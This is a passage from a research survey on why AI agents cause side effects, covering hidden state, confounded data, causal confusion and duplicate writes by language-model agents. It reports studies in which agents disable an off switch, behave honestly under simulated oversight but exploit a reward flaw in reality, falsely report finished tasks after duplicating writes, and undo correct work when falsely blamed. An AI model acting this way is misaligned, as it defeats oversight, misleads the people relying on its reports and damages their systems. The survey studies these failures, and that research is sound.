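The robot may also see an object but not what happens to it. Suppose it brushes past the vase, which wobbles and falls after the robot has left the room. A robot that plans with a correct model doesn't need to see this, because it predicts the fall and keeps its distance. If the robot instead learns from experience, what it learns depends on how its reward is computed, and formal definitions of a POMDP differ on that point. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as depending on the true state. The robot then loses 5 without seeing why, although it may still learn that brushing past vases tends to be followed by a loss. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) defines the reward as depending on the observation. The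 robot then loses nothing for damage out of view, and it could avoid a penalty by turning its camera away.

Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets feedback from a person may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the damage. An agent that has to discover side effects itself needs much more general knowledge. For example, it may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing that people mind.

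An agent can also lack any variable for the thing it damages. In the vase room, the robot's list of possible states might include its own position but nothing about vases. Belief updating does not help, because it only moves probability among the states on the list. The robot would also assign no value to looking, because no observation could change its plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. They also describe one in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, having mistaken it for dust. A robot that classifies everything as dirt, obstacle or clear floor would behave this way.

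Designers sometimes leave such a variable out, but a learning algorithm can also remove it. Many agents compress their observations into a smaller representation and discard what seems redundant. Li and colleagues' method builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same expected reward and lead to equivalent states. Under the original reward, which omitted the vase, a room with a whole vase is equivalent to a room with a broken one, provided the shards don't get in the robot's way. A representation built on that equivalence can merge the two rooms. If the designer later corrects the reward, the robot may have to learn a new representation before the correction has any effect. Li and colleagues designed their method to filter out sensor noise, and it earned at least 14% more reward than the alternatives on simulated robot tasks, but that score can't be used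 to detect the loss of a variable that the reward ignores.

### Writes that may already have happened

Some of the clearest measurements of unseen effects come from language-model agents, which act by sending requests to outside services. A request that changes something, such as charging a card or publishing a post, is called a write. If the service doesn't reply in time, the agent cannot tell whether the write took effect. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) proposes that tools should declare their effects. It cites a finding that frontier agents repeat a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt is still pending or the request arrived twice.

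*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) reports duplicate writes under two different faults. When the first request was still in flight, the six models that Li classes as frontier models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the write happened twice in 74% of episodes, even though the agent had sent the request only once and received an ordinary success message.

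Li built a simulated environment with six services, covering social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out twelve kinds of office task, each ending with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. The environment injected faults at chosen writes and recorded everything the services actually did, and Li graded the agents against this record. The study covers nine models and 25,930 episodes. Some episodes ran in a minimal program that passes the model's requests to the services, and others in one of three commercial agent programs, but the choice of program made little difference.

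When the service had acted and only its reply was lost, the frontier models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes. They checked the service's records, found the write and did not resend it. Checking failed when the request was still in transit, because the agent found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records update after a documented delay. They waited out that delay from the moment of the error, but it began only when the first request took effect, and they could not know when that would be.

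Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. If the first request takes effect only after a long delay, every check until then gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that is certain to finish the task when the request is lost must resend at some point, so it will also resend when the request is delayed, if the delay is long enough. The agent cannot decide what to do from such a check, just as it could not from the camera that was right only 60% of the time. Checking can even mislead the agent. In episodes with a fault that could cause a duplicate, frontier agents produced one 13% of the time when the service offered no way to check. They usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer and replied after 15 simulated minutes. When the agents could check for themselves, the rate was about 30%, because they trusted an empty record.

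An idempotency key lets an agent safely resend a request without knowing whether the first one arrived. The key is a label that the sender attaches to a request, and the service carries out only one request with a given label. In the original environment, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then changed the environment so that every write operation accepted keys, and ran four of the models again.

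| What really happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, few keys | Duplicates, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service acted, reply lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Service acted, then reported an error | Server error | 21% | 6% |
| Service acted 90 seconds later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

The overall rate fell from 28% to 4%. These figures cover a wider set of faults than the range of 56–74% that Kovalenko and Redchych quote next to them. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they resent it.

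Waiting was a good substitute only when the delay was short and known. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited up to an hour before checking achieved exactly one write in 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. When a program attached keys automatically, the rate was 94% and episodes took a minute and a half. The services were simulated and Li chose the delays, so the 56% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It may also understate the problem, because duplicates from requests in flight rose from 58% to 71% in a matched comparison of six models when Li removed the instruction to act exactly once.

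In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A customer might have paid twice, for example, while the person who assigned the job believed that everything was in order.

### Changing what others know

That false belief is an epistemic side effect, a change in what someone knows or believes that was not part of the agent's task. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) counts only true beliefs as knowledge, so by that definition people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. If somebody secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, a housemate who was expecting cake after dinner still expects it, but is now wrong.

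An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misread, or by changing something without anyone noticing. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by changing a password without telling them. Even a true belief may do harm. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, Bob thinks that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open, but it is open and there is a pandemic. When his virtual assistant tells him the mall is open, he goes there and is infected.

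Epistemic side effects matter most under partial observability. If everyone could see the whole state, nobody could be left with a false belief about whether the vase was broken. McIlraith (2023), in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical damage because they are harder to detect. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they cannot inspect a belief in someone else's head.

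Klassen and colleagues extend an earlier method of theirs, which rewards an agent for leaving other agents able to do well. The robot acts first and a person acts afterwards. When the robot finishes, it receives a bonus proportional to the reward that the person can then expect. The earlier method calculated that expectation from the final state s alone. This fails when the person sees only part of the state, because what they do depends on what they have observed. If the dishes are in the wrong cupboard, the person's prospects depend on whether they saw the robot put them there. The new bonus therefore uses

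E[V(h, s)],

where h is everything the person has observed and V is the total reward they can expect given both h and s. The average covers the different aims and habits that the person might have.

The test takes place in a small simulated kitchen. The robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then leaves. The person cannot see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. The table shows the reward the person lost because of the robot's actions.

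| What the person faces | Robot with its task reward only | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the dishes, will try both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs the utensils, will try both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs the dishes, will try only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor, with a warning sign in the robot's way | 10 | 10 | 0 |
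| Expired food in a cupboard that the robot has opened | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot with only its task reward put everything in the nearest cupboard. The one that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the cupboard the person could reach fastest. Only the third robot returned each item to where the person would look for it, which reduced its own reward by 4 units. It was also the only one that walked around the sign instead of knocking it over.

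In the last row of the table, the robot closes the cupboard door, so the person never learns that there is food inside and doesn't eat it. The robot makes the person better off, but does so by keeping them ignorant. A bonus that depends only on how well people do would also reward a lie that made them act more sensibly. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no direct way to penalise false beliefs and has trouble with tasks whose purpose is to find something out. Capping the bonus at what the person could have expected before the robot started would remove the incentive to improve on the original situation, but the robot would still receive no penalty for a false belief that left the person no worse off.

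The robot in the experiments was also given a full view of the kitchen and a set of possible policies for the person, which Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand. A robot with a badly placed camera would need beliefs about the room and about what the people in it believe. Klassen and colleagues suggest drawing on epistemic planning, a branch of AI that has languages for describing such beliefs. *E-PDDL* (2021) describes one that records who observes each action. For instance, an onlooker may see someone peek into a box without learning what is in it, and the planner works out what each of them then knows. Classical versions of epistemic logic assume that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which is untrue of people.

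### Hidden state and hidden confounder

The vase that the camera misses is a hidden state, and it is also a hidden confounder if it influenced the actions in the robot's training data. This cannot happen while the robot chooses its own actions from its own observations. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) shows that, given what the agent has seen and done so far, its next action is independent of the hidden state. The robot takes the direct route equally often whether or not the vase is there, so the breakage rate in its own records is the true rate of 20%.

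Suppose instead that an operator who can see the floor steers the robot, taking the detour whenever the vase is on the path. The robot records the path and the outcome, but still cannot see the vase. In these records the direct path never breaks anything. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the difference as two averages over the hidden variable u:

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

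The first describes what the records show after action a, and the second describes what happens if the robot sets its action to a. They differ only in the last factor. Among the operator's direct crossings, the probability of a vase on the path is 0, so the direct path appears to be worth 6. When the robot chooses for itself, the probability is 0.2 and the path is worth 5. The error doesn't change the robot's choice here, because 5 is still more than the detour is worth. If the vase stood there half the time, the direct path would be worth only 3.5, but the robot would still take it and break the vase on half its trips.

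*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a hidden state as a modelling problem and a hidden confounder as an identification problem. An agent can represent its uncertainty about a hidden state and plan accordingly, whereas confounded data biases its estimates without any warning. The same variable can pose either problem. For example, a doctor may only partly observe the severity of a patient's illness, or severity may have affected both the treatment and the outcome in the records.

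Memory helps the robot only if the vase tends to stay in place between crossings. If the owners move it to a random place before every crossing, the robot cannot use yesterday's crossing to predict where it is today. If they leave it where it is for weeks, the robot can infer from one quiet crossing that the path is probably clear. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) likewise distinguishes between hidden variables that are redrawn at each step and those that persist. Combining this distinction with the question of who chose the recorded actions gives four cases.

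| | Recorded actions did not depend on the hidden variable | Recorded actions depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each step | An ordinary MDP over what the agent observes | Biased estimates, but no need for memory |
| Persists over time | The agent needs memory or a belief state | Biased estimates and a need for memory |

In the lower left case, many standard methods for estimating a policy's value give wrong estimates even when the data are perfectly randomised. Because there is a hidden state, the observations and actions alone do not form an MDP.

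Hidden state and confounding also need different remedies. If part of the state is hidden from the robot, it can look, remember what it saw earlier or get a better camera. If its data are confounded, it needs recordings that include what the operator saw, or crossings in which the choice of path was unrelated to the vase. More recordings like the ones it already has would leave its estimate for the direct path at 6.

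## When the agent is wrong about what causes what

The robot that learned from an operator's crossings valued the direct path too highly, at 6, because the operator had taken that path only when the floor was clear. The robot treated a correlation in its records as an effect of its own action. According to the causal explanation of side effects, which generalises from such cases, agents change things their tasks gave them no reason to change because their world models are wrong about what their actions cause.

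An agent with accurate beliefs can still cause damage if its reward is incomplete, so false beliefs about causes do not explain every side effect. When such beliefs are the cause, the remedy has to correct them.

At least one research grant seems, from its title, to have combined causal reasoning with the prevention of side effects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists $10,000 for "Counterfactual impact minimization", granted to Vincent Luczkow, then a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Adam Gleave, who wrote the rationale, called the grant slightly risky because Luczkow had a limited track record, but thought it had little downside. He described the project only by its title and offered no hypothesis about why side effects occur. Later that year, in his master's thesis, *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Luczkow (2020) studied how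 an agent could learn a causal model that predicts the next state of its environment.

### Missed harm and imagined benefit

An agent that is wrong about what its actions cause can fail to predict the damage they will do, or expect them to help with its task when they won't.

A robot that underestimates how easily porcelain breaks may fail to predict that it will break a vase, but this error affects its behaviour only if its reward penalises the breakage. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider some gaps in an agent's model inevitable, whether a person wrote the model or a machine learned it, so even an agent with a correct reward will fail to predict some harms.

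An agent can cause a side effect by pursuing an imagined benefit, even if its reward doesn't account for the damage. Suppose a robot believes that the lift comes sooner when a window is open. It opens the window before every trip, and the people in the room get cold. The robot does this only because of its false belief, since opening the window doesn't increase its reward for fast trips.

| | Reward omits the damage | Reward counts the damage |
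|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The error makes no difference | The agent does damage it would otherwise have avoided |
| Imagined benefit | The agent does damage for no gain | The agent still does the damage if the imagined gain exceeds the penalty |

An agent can also cause side effects by trying to prevent a harm it has only imagined. For example, it might scratch a wooden floor by dragging a cabinet away from a radiator that was never going to damage the cabinet. The benefit of moving the cabinet is also imagined.

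### A door opened for nothing

An agent can wrongly conclude from accurate records that an action is beneficial. Suppose workers in a building receive deliveries while a robot records whether they opened a side door and whether each delivery succeeded. A supervisor is present half the time, but the robot does not record when. The workers open the door with probability 0.9 when the supervisor is there and 0.1 otherwise. Deliveries succeed with probability 0.9 when the supervisor is there and 0.5 otherwise, whether or not the door is open.

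```
         Supervisor
          |      |
          v      v
        Door   Delivery
```

Over 1,000 deliveries, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor present | 405 of 450 succeed | 45 of 50 succeed |
| Supervisor absent | 25 of 50 succeed | 225 of 450 succeed |
| What the robot's records show | 430 of 500 (0.86) | 270 of 500 (0.54) |

In the records, an open door goes with a success rate 0.32 higher. Within each of the first two rows, however, the door makes no difference. If the robot sets the door itself, the supervisor is still there half the time, so the probability of success is

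0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

under both do(Door = open) and do(Door = closed).

The robot now takes over. It earns 10 for each successful delivery and loses 1 for opening the door. An open door also lets out heat, which the people in the building value at 1.5, but the reward does not include the lost heat.

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the records | 8.6 − 1 = 7.6 | 5.4 |
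| True value | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 |

The robot opens the door every time. Correcting only its causal belief would make it leave the door closed, even though its reward would still not account for the heat. With only the reward corrected, the robot would value the open door at 6.1 and the closed door at 5.4, so it would keep opening the door.

Keeping the door closed raises the true task reward, so the lost heat is an unnecessary side effect even for someone who will accept no loss on the task. But the robot calculates that keeping the door closed would lower the task reward by 2.2. If a method gave the agent some slack to avoid side effects, the agent would therefore still leave the door open unless the slack was at least 2.2, even if the method used the exact value people placed on the heat.

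Continuing to learn may not help the robot either. It expected a success rate of 0.86 and gets 0.70, so it lowers its estimate for the open door. The new estimate is still higher than its estimate of 0.54 for the closed door, so the robot keeps opening it. The robot has to try leaving the door closed to discover its mistake.

### Copying an expert

An agent can also misunderstand what caused someone else's actions. In imitation learning, the agent has no reward function and learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and a light on the dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car can learn to brake when the light is on, rather than when there is a pedestrian ahead.

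Ordinary training would not expose this mistake. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the car has to predict the driver's action ten times a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the moment braking starts and the moment after it ends, so it gets 598 of 600 predictions right each minute. But when the car drives itself, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it never begins to brake.

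De Haan and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot, three Atari games and a simple control problem. They trained some imitators with access to the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games, and others without it. The imitators with the extra information performed worse when they had to act for themselves. This is surprising from a statistical point of view, since a learner that can ignore useless information should not suffer from having it. The previous action helped predict the expert's next action but did not cause it.

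To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, each representing a guess about which inputs caused the expert's actions. They then chose between the guesses by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the policy and measuring its reward. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because the light and the brake would still have been correlated.

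Causal confusion causes side effects only indirectly. The imitator doesn't predict what will happen to the pedestrian, so it hasn't overlooked a harm or imagined a benefit. But an agent that plans with what it learned from such recordings can make the same mistake about the consequences of its own actions, as the robot with the door did.

### An agent's own actions as evidence

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next event in a recording. It can also control a robot that carries out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, show that such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, as if an informed expert had chosen them.

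The operator in the vase room can see the floor, and the vase stands on the direct path 20% of the time. Suppose the operator always goes direct when the path is clear, and only 1% of the time when it is blocked. A model trained on these recordings, but without a view of the floor, begins a crossing with "direct" about 80% of the time. It then infers from its own choice that the path is almost certainly clear, because in the recordings that choice nearly always meant a clear path.

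Write u for the hidden position of the vase, a for the action and o for what the model observes next. The model computes

P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) × P(a | u) × P(o | u, a),

but when the model itself chose the action, the right calculation is

P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) × P(o | u, a).

The factor P(a | u) is the probability that the operator chose action a given the vase's position u. Because the operator could see the vase, the operator's action carries information about its position, but an action the model takes without having seen the vase does not.

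The mistake also makes the model give too little weight to later warnings. Suppose the robot has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, like the better camera considered earlier, and the sensor reports an obstacle after the robot has set off. The probability of a vase should then rise to 69%. The deluded model raises it to only about 2%, because it still treats its own choice as strong evidence that the path is clear. It therefore misses a harm, even though its predictions would have been accurate if the operator had been in control.

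Ortega and colleagues propose that models treat their own actions as interventions and update their beliefs only on what they observe. They also show how training can produce this behaviour. A model rewarded for predicting the action that was taken learns to treat actions as evidence. If the model instead acts and a teacher tells it what the expert would have done, it can learn to treat its actions as interventions. The teacher must be able to say what the expert would do in situations that the model's own actions led to, which a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

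### Superstitious actions

An agent can wrongly infer a benefit from too few trials, even without recordings from other people. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported something similar in animals in *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948). He gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and six of eight birds developed a habit, such as turning in circles or swinging their heads. Skinner proposed that each bird repeated whatever it was doing when food arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and disputed his account, because different birds ended up doing much the same things, which chance rewards would not explain.

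Chance rewards can lead a simple learning algorithm to keep repeating an action that doesn't improve its success, whether or not they do so in pigeons. Suppose a robot without any records has to learn whether to open the door, and its deliveries succeed with probability 0.7 either way. It tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate. The probability that the delivery with the door closed fails and the one with the door open succeeds is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The robot's estimates are then 0 for closed and 1 for open. As it makes more deliveries with the door open, the estimate for open falls towards 0.7 but never reaches 0, so the robot never tries the closed door again.

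The robot keeps the habit because it never corrects its underestimate of the closed door. The lucky success doesn't sustain the habit, since the robot keeps collecting evidence about the open door and so corrects its overestimate of it.

Occasional random trials would fix this, but slowly if the useless action reduces the reward only slightly. Suppose opening the door lowers the expected reward by as much as a one-percentage-point drop in the success rate would. The robot needs about 4,200 deliveries with the door open and another 4,200 with it closed before the random error in the difference between the two success rates is typically as small as one point. In the meantime, it may open the door thousands of times. Random trials can also cause damage, because a robot that tries every action in a room will eventually try walking into the vase.

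### When the agent's actions are not carried out

Algorithms can also contain assumptions about what will happen after an action. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced, for instance by a supervisor or a motor fault. They extend the MDP to a modified-action Markov decision process by adding a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that the policy chooses a.

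Whether an agent takes the modifications into account depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning moves its estimate towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It therefore assumes that it will be able to carry out that best action. An alternative algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions that are identical in an ordinary MDP. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, whether or not that action happens. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happened.

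Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for modifications in future steps but ignores them in the current one. These results assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest observed reward, such as evolution strategies, optimize an objective that accounts for all modifications.

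Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward on its way to a goal, but afterwards many of its actions are random. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent has disabled an off switch.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no |
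| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |
| Evolution strategies | no | yes |

The agents that drink the whisky fail to account for a harm. They experienced the random actions throughout training, but their update rule treats those actions as uninformative about how well the agent will be able to act in future, and more training does not correct this.

In the off-switch world, the same wrong assumption prevents a side effect. Q-learning leaves the switch alone because its estimates don't account for the supervisor's interruptions, so disabling the switch seems useless. The agents that do account for interruptions disable it, which people would object to. They do so because they understand cause and effect more accurately and their reward does not protect the switch. Correcting an agent's causal beliefs can therefore add side effects as well as remove them.

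In a third test, the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality. In both, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates it and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. Q-learning tries to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor usually catches it. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here, despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

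### Agents that accept false blame

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible example in current language-model agents. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent has finished some work correctly, or has taken over correct work, and is then falsely told that this work caused a later problem. The agent can't reach the system that holds the evidence against the claim. The claim doesn't name a fix, so the agent chooses any change itself. The safe response is to leave the work as it is and ask for the missing evidence.

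Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying a fixed set of later events. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a web certificate's configuration for a fault, and the replay attempts 60 secure connections to the site. All 60 connections fail if the agent removes the configuration and succeed if it doesn't. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, a commercial agent program, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7.

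In some of these runs, the agent seems to have imagined a benefit. An agent that believes its work caused the fault will expect undoing the work to help, and the resulting outage is a side effect of that false belief. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, damaged the work in 60% of runs, and in 95% of those runs it accepted the blame and then made the destructive change.

A mistaken causal model explains other runs poorly. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.66% of runs, and in well over half of those it had already cited the evidence for keeping it. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the configuration would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway. It may have expected the removal to fix the original fault, but giving in to the person who made the accusation is at least as good an explanation. Average damage was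 higher when the accusation came from someone in authority than under any other kind of pressure in the study.

An agent that accepts blame may not believe it was at fault. A language model judged from the transcripts whether each agent had accepted the accusation, and it agreed with human experts in 85% of the runs they checked. But a transcript that shows an agent admitting fault may not show what the agent expected its change to achieve. How often an agent accepted blame also depended on the program used to run the model. When Mao and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in a different agent program, OpenCode, the share of runs in which it accepted blame rose from 29% to 43%, and the share with damage rose from 27% to 43%. Its score for failing to recognise the evidence rose by only about two points out of 100.

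Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by telling two of the models, across four agent programs, to present new, checkable evidence before undoing any verified work. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.89% to 13.15%. The drop could mean that the agents had been too quick to accept a causal claim, or that they had needed permission to refuse. The study did not include true accusations, so an agent that never undid anything would have had a perfect damage score.

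### What an agent can learn by acting

The main objection to the causal explanation is that reinforcement learning already solves the problem. An agent that learns online performs its own experiments by acting and observing the results. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* argues that no hidden confounder affects both the actions and the rewards of such an agent, because the agent has access to everything that influenced its choice of action. If the robot with the door had experimented from the start, it would have found a success rate of 0.70 both ways.

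The argument rests on a short lemma. If X includes all the direct causes of action A, then for any outcome Y

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

The agent can therefore choose its actions in response to what it sees, as long as it compares their results within the same situation. Suppose the robot can see the supervisor and opens the door more often when the supervisor is there. Its overall success rate will be higher with the door open, but if it looks separately at days with and without the supervisor, it will find that opening the door makes no difference to the success rate in either group.

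Luczkow argues that choosing an action in response to the state is not an intervention, because the causal graph still has an arrow from the state into the action. This is partly a matter of terminology. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses "soft intervention" for a change that preserves some of a variable's dependence on its causes. The lemma shows that the remaining arrow is not a problem if the agent takes the state into account.

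The objection is correct for an agent that keeps track of what it has seen, chooses its own actions and tries the alternatives often enough. It is also correct for some agents that learn from other people's records, if the learner and the person who acted based their decisions on the same observations. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* gives the example of AlphaGo, which DeepMind first trained on games by expert players. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so the experts' moves did not depend on hidden information missing from the records.

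Many records do leave something out. In another of the paper's examples, a car learns from human drivers who react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the learner receives only the positions and speeds of other cars. A sports coach watching a player shoot may not know about an injury that affects both the player's decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The objection does not refute the causal explanation in such cases. Deng and colleagues also consider agents especially prone to spurious correlations in offline learning and under partial observability.

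An agent that learns entirely from its own actions can also wrongly learn that an action is beneficial if it forgets what it did. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) simulated a dog that wants to go for a walk in the sun. The dog can see a barometer and the current weather. High pressure makes sunshine more likely and usually produces a high reading, but the dog can also press a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the pressure. Its other options are to wait or to leave, with or without a coat. Waiting and pressing the button each give a reward of -1. Walking without a coat gives a reward of 8 in the sun and -8 in the rain.

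After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. If pressure varies independently from one period to the next, the chance of sun after the dog presses the button is only 0.5, and leaving without a coat earns 0 on average. The dog should therefore wait for a genuine high reading. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, learned to wait in all ten runs and earned 4.15 on average. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05.

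The dog's state did not record whether it had just pressed the button, so it could not tell a genuine high reading from one it had produced. Nobody else's behaviour confounded its data. Ashton suggests that DQN pooled the two kinds of reading in its memory of past experience, and that DQN's learning about policies other than the one it is following may also matter. Langlois and Everitt's results count against the second suggestion as a general explanation, since virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still behaves like Q-learning. Another possible explanation is that A2C normally adds up rewards over several steps, so the disappointing walk after a press counts directly against the press. Two algorithms with default settings are not enough to decide between these explanations. Ashton notes that including past actions in the state might solve the problem.

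The lemma still holds in this case because it requires the dog to take into account everything that influenced its actions, and for a single decision the dog does. But the value of pressing the button depends on what a high reading means afterwards, and the dog's estimate averages over readings with different causes. This is a form of the hidden-state problem in which the dog itself created the hidden state.

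An agent also knows little about actions it has rarely tried, even when its data are not confounded. The robot that gave up on the closed door after one failure had this problem, though it learned only from its own experience. The problem is worse if the agent starts with other people's records and adds its own. If the robot starts with the 1,000 recorded deliveries and then makes 500 of its own with the door closed, its estimate for the closed door rises only from 0.54 to 0.62, because half of its closed-door data still come from the confounded records.

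The agent may also lack full control over its actions. Suppose a supervisor can see ice on the loading ramp and sometimes overrides the robot's decision to cross it. The robot cannot see the ice. If it records only the actions it ends up taking, its crossings will mostly be on days without ice, and it will underestimate the danger. Although it is learning online, the supervisor's decisions confound its data. It could avoid this by recording which actions it chose and which the supervisor imposed.

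Some causal questions remain open even after unlimited experiments. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* separates asking what would happen under a different action from asking, after seeing an outcome, what would have happened if the action had been different. Suppose deliveries succeed 70% of the time whether a door is open or closed, and one fails with the door open. If the door never matters, that delivery would also have failed with the door closed. But the success rates would be the same if deliveries needed the door open on 30% of days, needed it closed on another 30%, and succeeded either way on the rest. In that case, the failed delivery would have succeeded with the door closed. Only a causal model that goes beyond the success rates can distinguish the two cases.

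A causal belief that an agent learns correctly in one environment can also be wrong in another. Suppose couriers in the robot's first building come to the side door, so opening it raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot learns this correctly by trying both options. Its owners then move it to a building where couriers use the loading bay and the side door makes no difference. The robot will keep opening the door and letting out the heat until it has tried enough deliveries with the door closed to learn that opening it doesn't help. If it had learned why the door helped in the first building, it could have checked where couriers arrive in the new one and left the door closed from the first day.

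## Telling the three causes apart

All three causes can have the same result, a broken vase. To find which one was responsible, an experimenter can correct one component of the robot at a time, return the robot and the vase to their starting positions, and check whether the robot still breaks the vase. Correcting the reward means adding the loss of 5 for a broken vase, correcting the observations means telling the robot where the vase is, and correcting the world model means giving the robot the true chance that a collision breaks porcelain. If the vase survives after one of these corrections, the corrected component was at fault.

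### Eight robots and one vase

Suppose the vase stands on the direct path today. The owners keep it there 20% of the time, so a robot that cannot see the vase but knows how porcelain behaves estimates the chance of breakage at 0.2. A robot that sees the vase but has a wrong model of how porcelain behaves estimates it at 0.1. A robot with both faults estimates it at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The direct path is worth 6 if the reward ignores the vase, and 6 minus 5 times the robot's estimate if the reward counts it. The detour is always worth 4.

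| Reward counts the vase | Robot sees the vase | Model is right | Believed chance of breakage | Value of direct path | Vase | Repairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | survives | none |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 6 | breaks | reward |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 | 5 | breaks | observation |
| yes | yes | no | 0.1 | 5.5 | breaks | model |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 | 6 | breaks | reward and observation |
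| no | yes | no | 0.1 | 6 | breaks | reward and model |
| yes | no | no | 0.02 | 5.9 | breaks | observation and model |
| no | no | no | 0.02 | 6 | breaks | all three |

The vase survives in only one of the eight cases. Replacing one component saves it in the three cases with a single fault, but not in the other four. An engineer who has the robot in the last row might correct the reward, see the vase break, and restore the old reward before trying the camera and then the model in the same way. Each component would seem to be working correctly. Leaving each repair in place while trying the next avoids this mistake. The engineer can also start with a fault-free robot and introduce each fault separately, which shows that each is enough to break the vase.

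The replacement also has to be correct, and stopping the damage does not prove that it is. If the robot cannot see the vase, it takes the detour once the penalty exceeds 10, because the detour reduces its reward by 2 and 0.2 × 10 = 2. If its model is wrong instead, the penalty must exceed 20, and if it has both faults, the penalty must exceed 100. Somebody who raised the penalty until the breakages stopped would wrongly conclude that the original penalty was too small. The owners value the vase at only 5, and a robot that cannot see it now takes the detour on every trip, including the 80% when the path is clear. With the vase valued at 5, each trip earns an average reward of 4 when it could earn 5.

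### When there is no single cause

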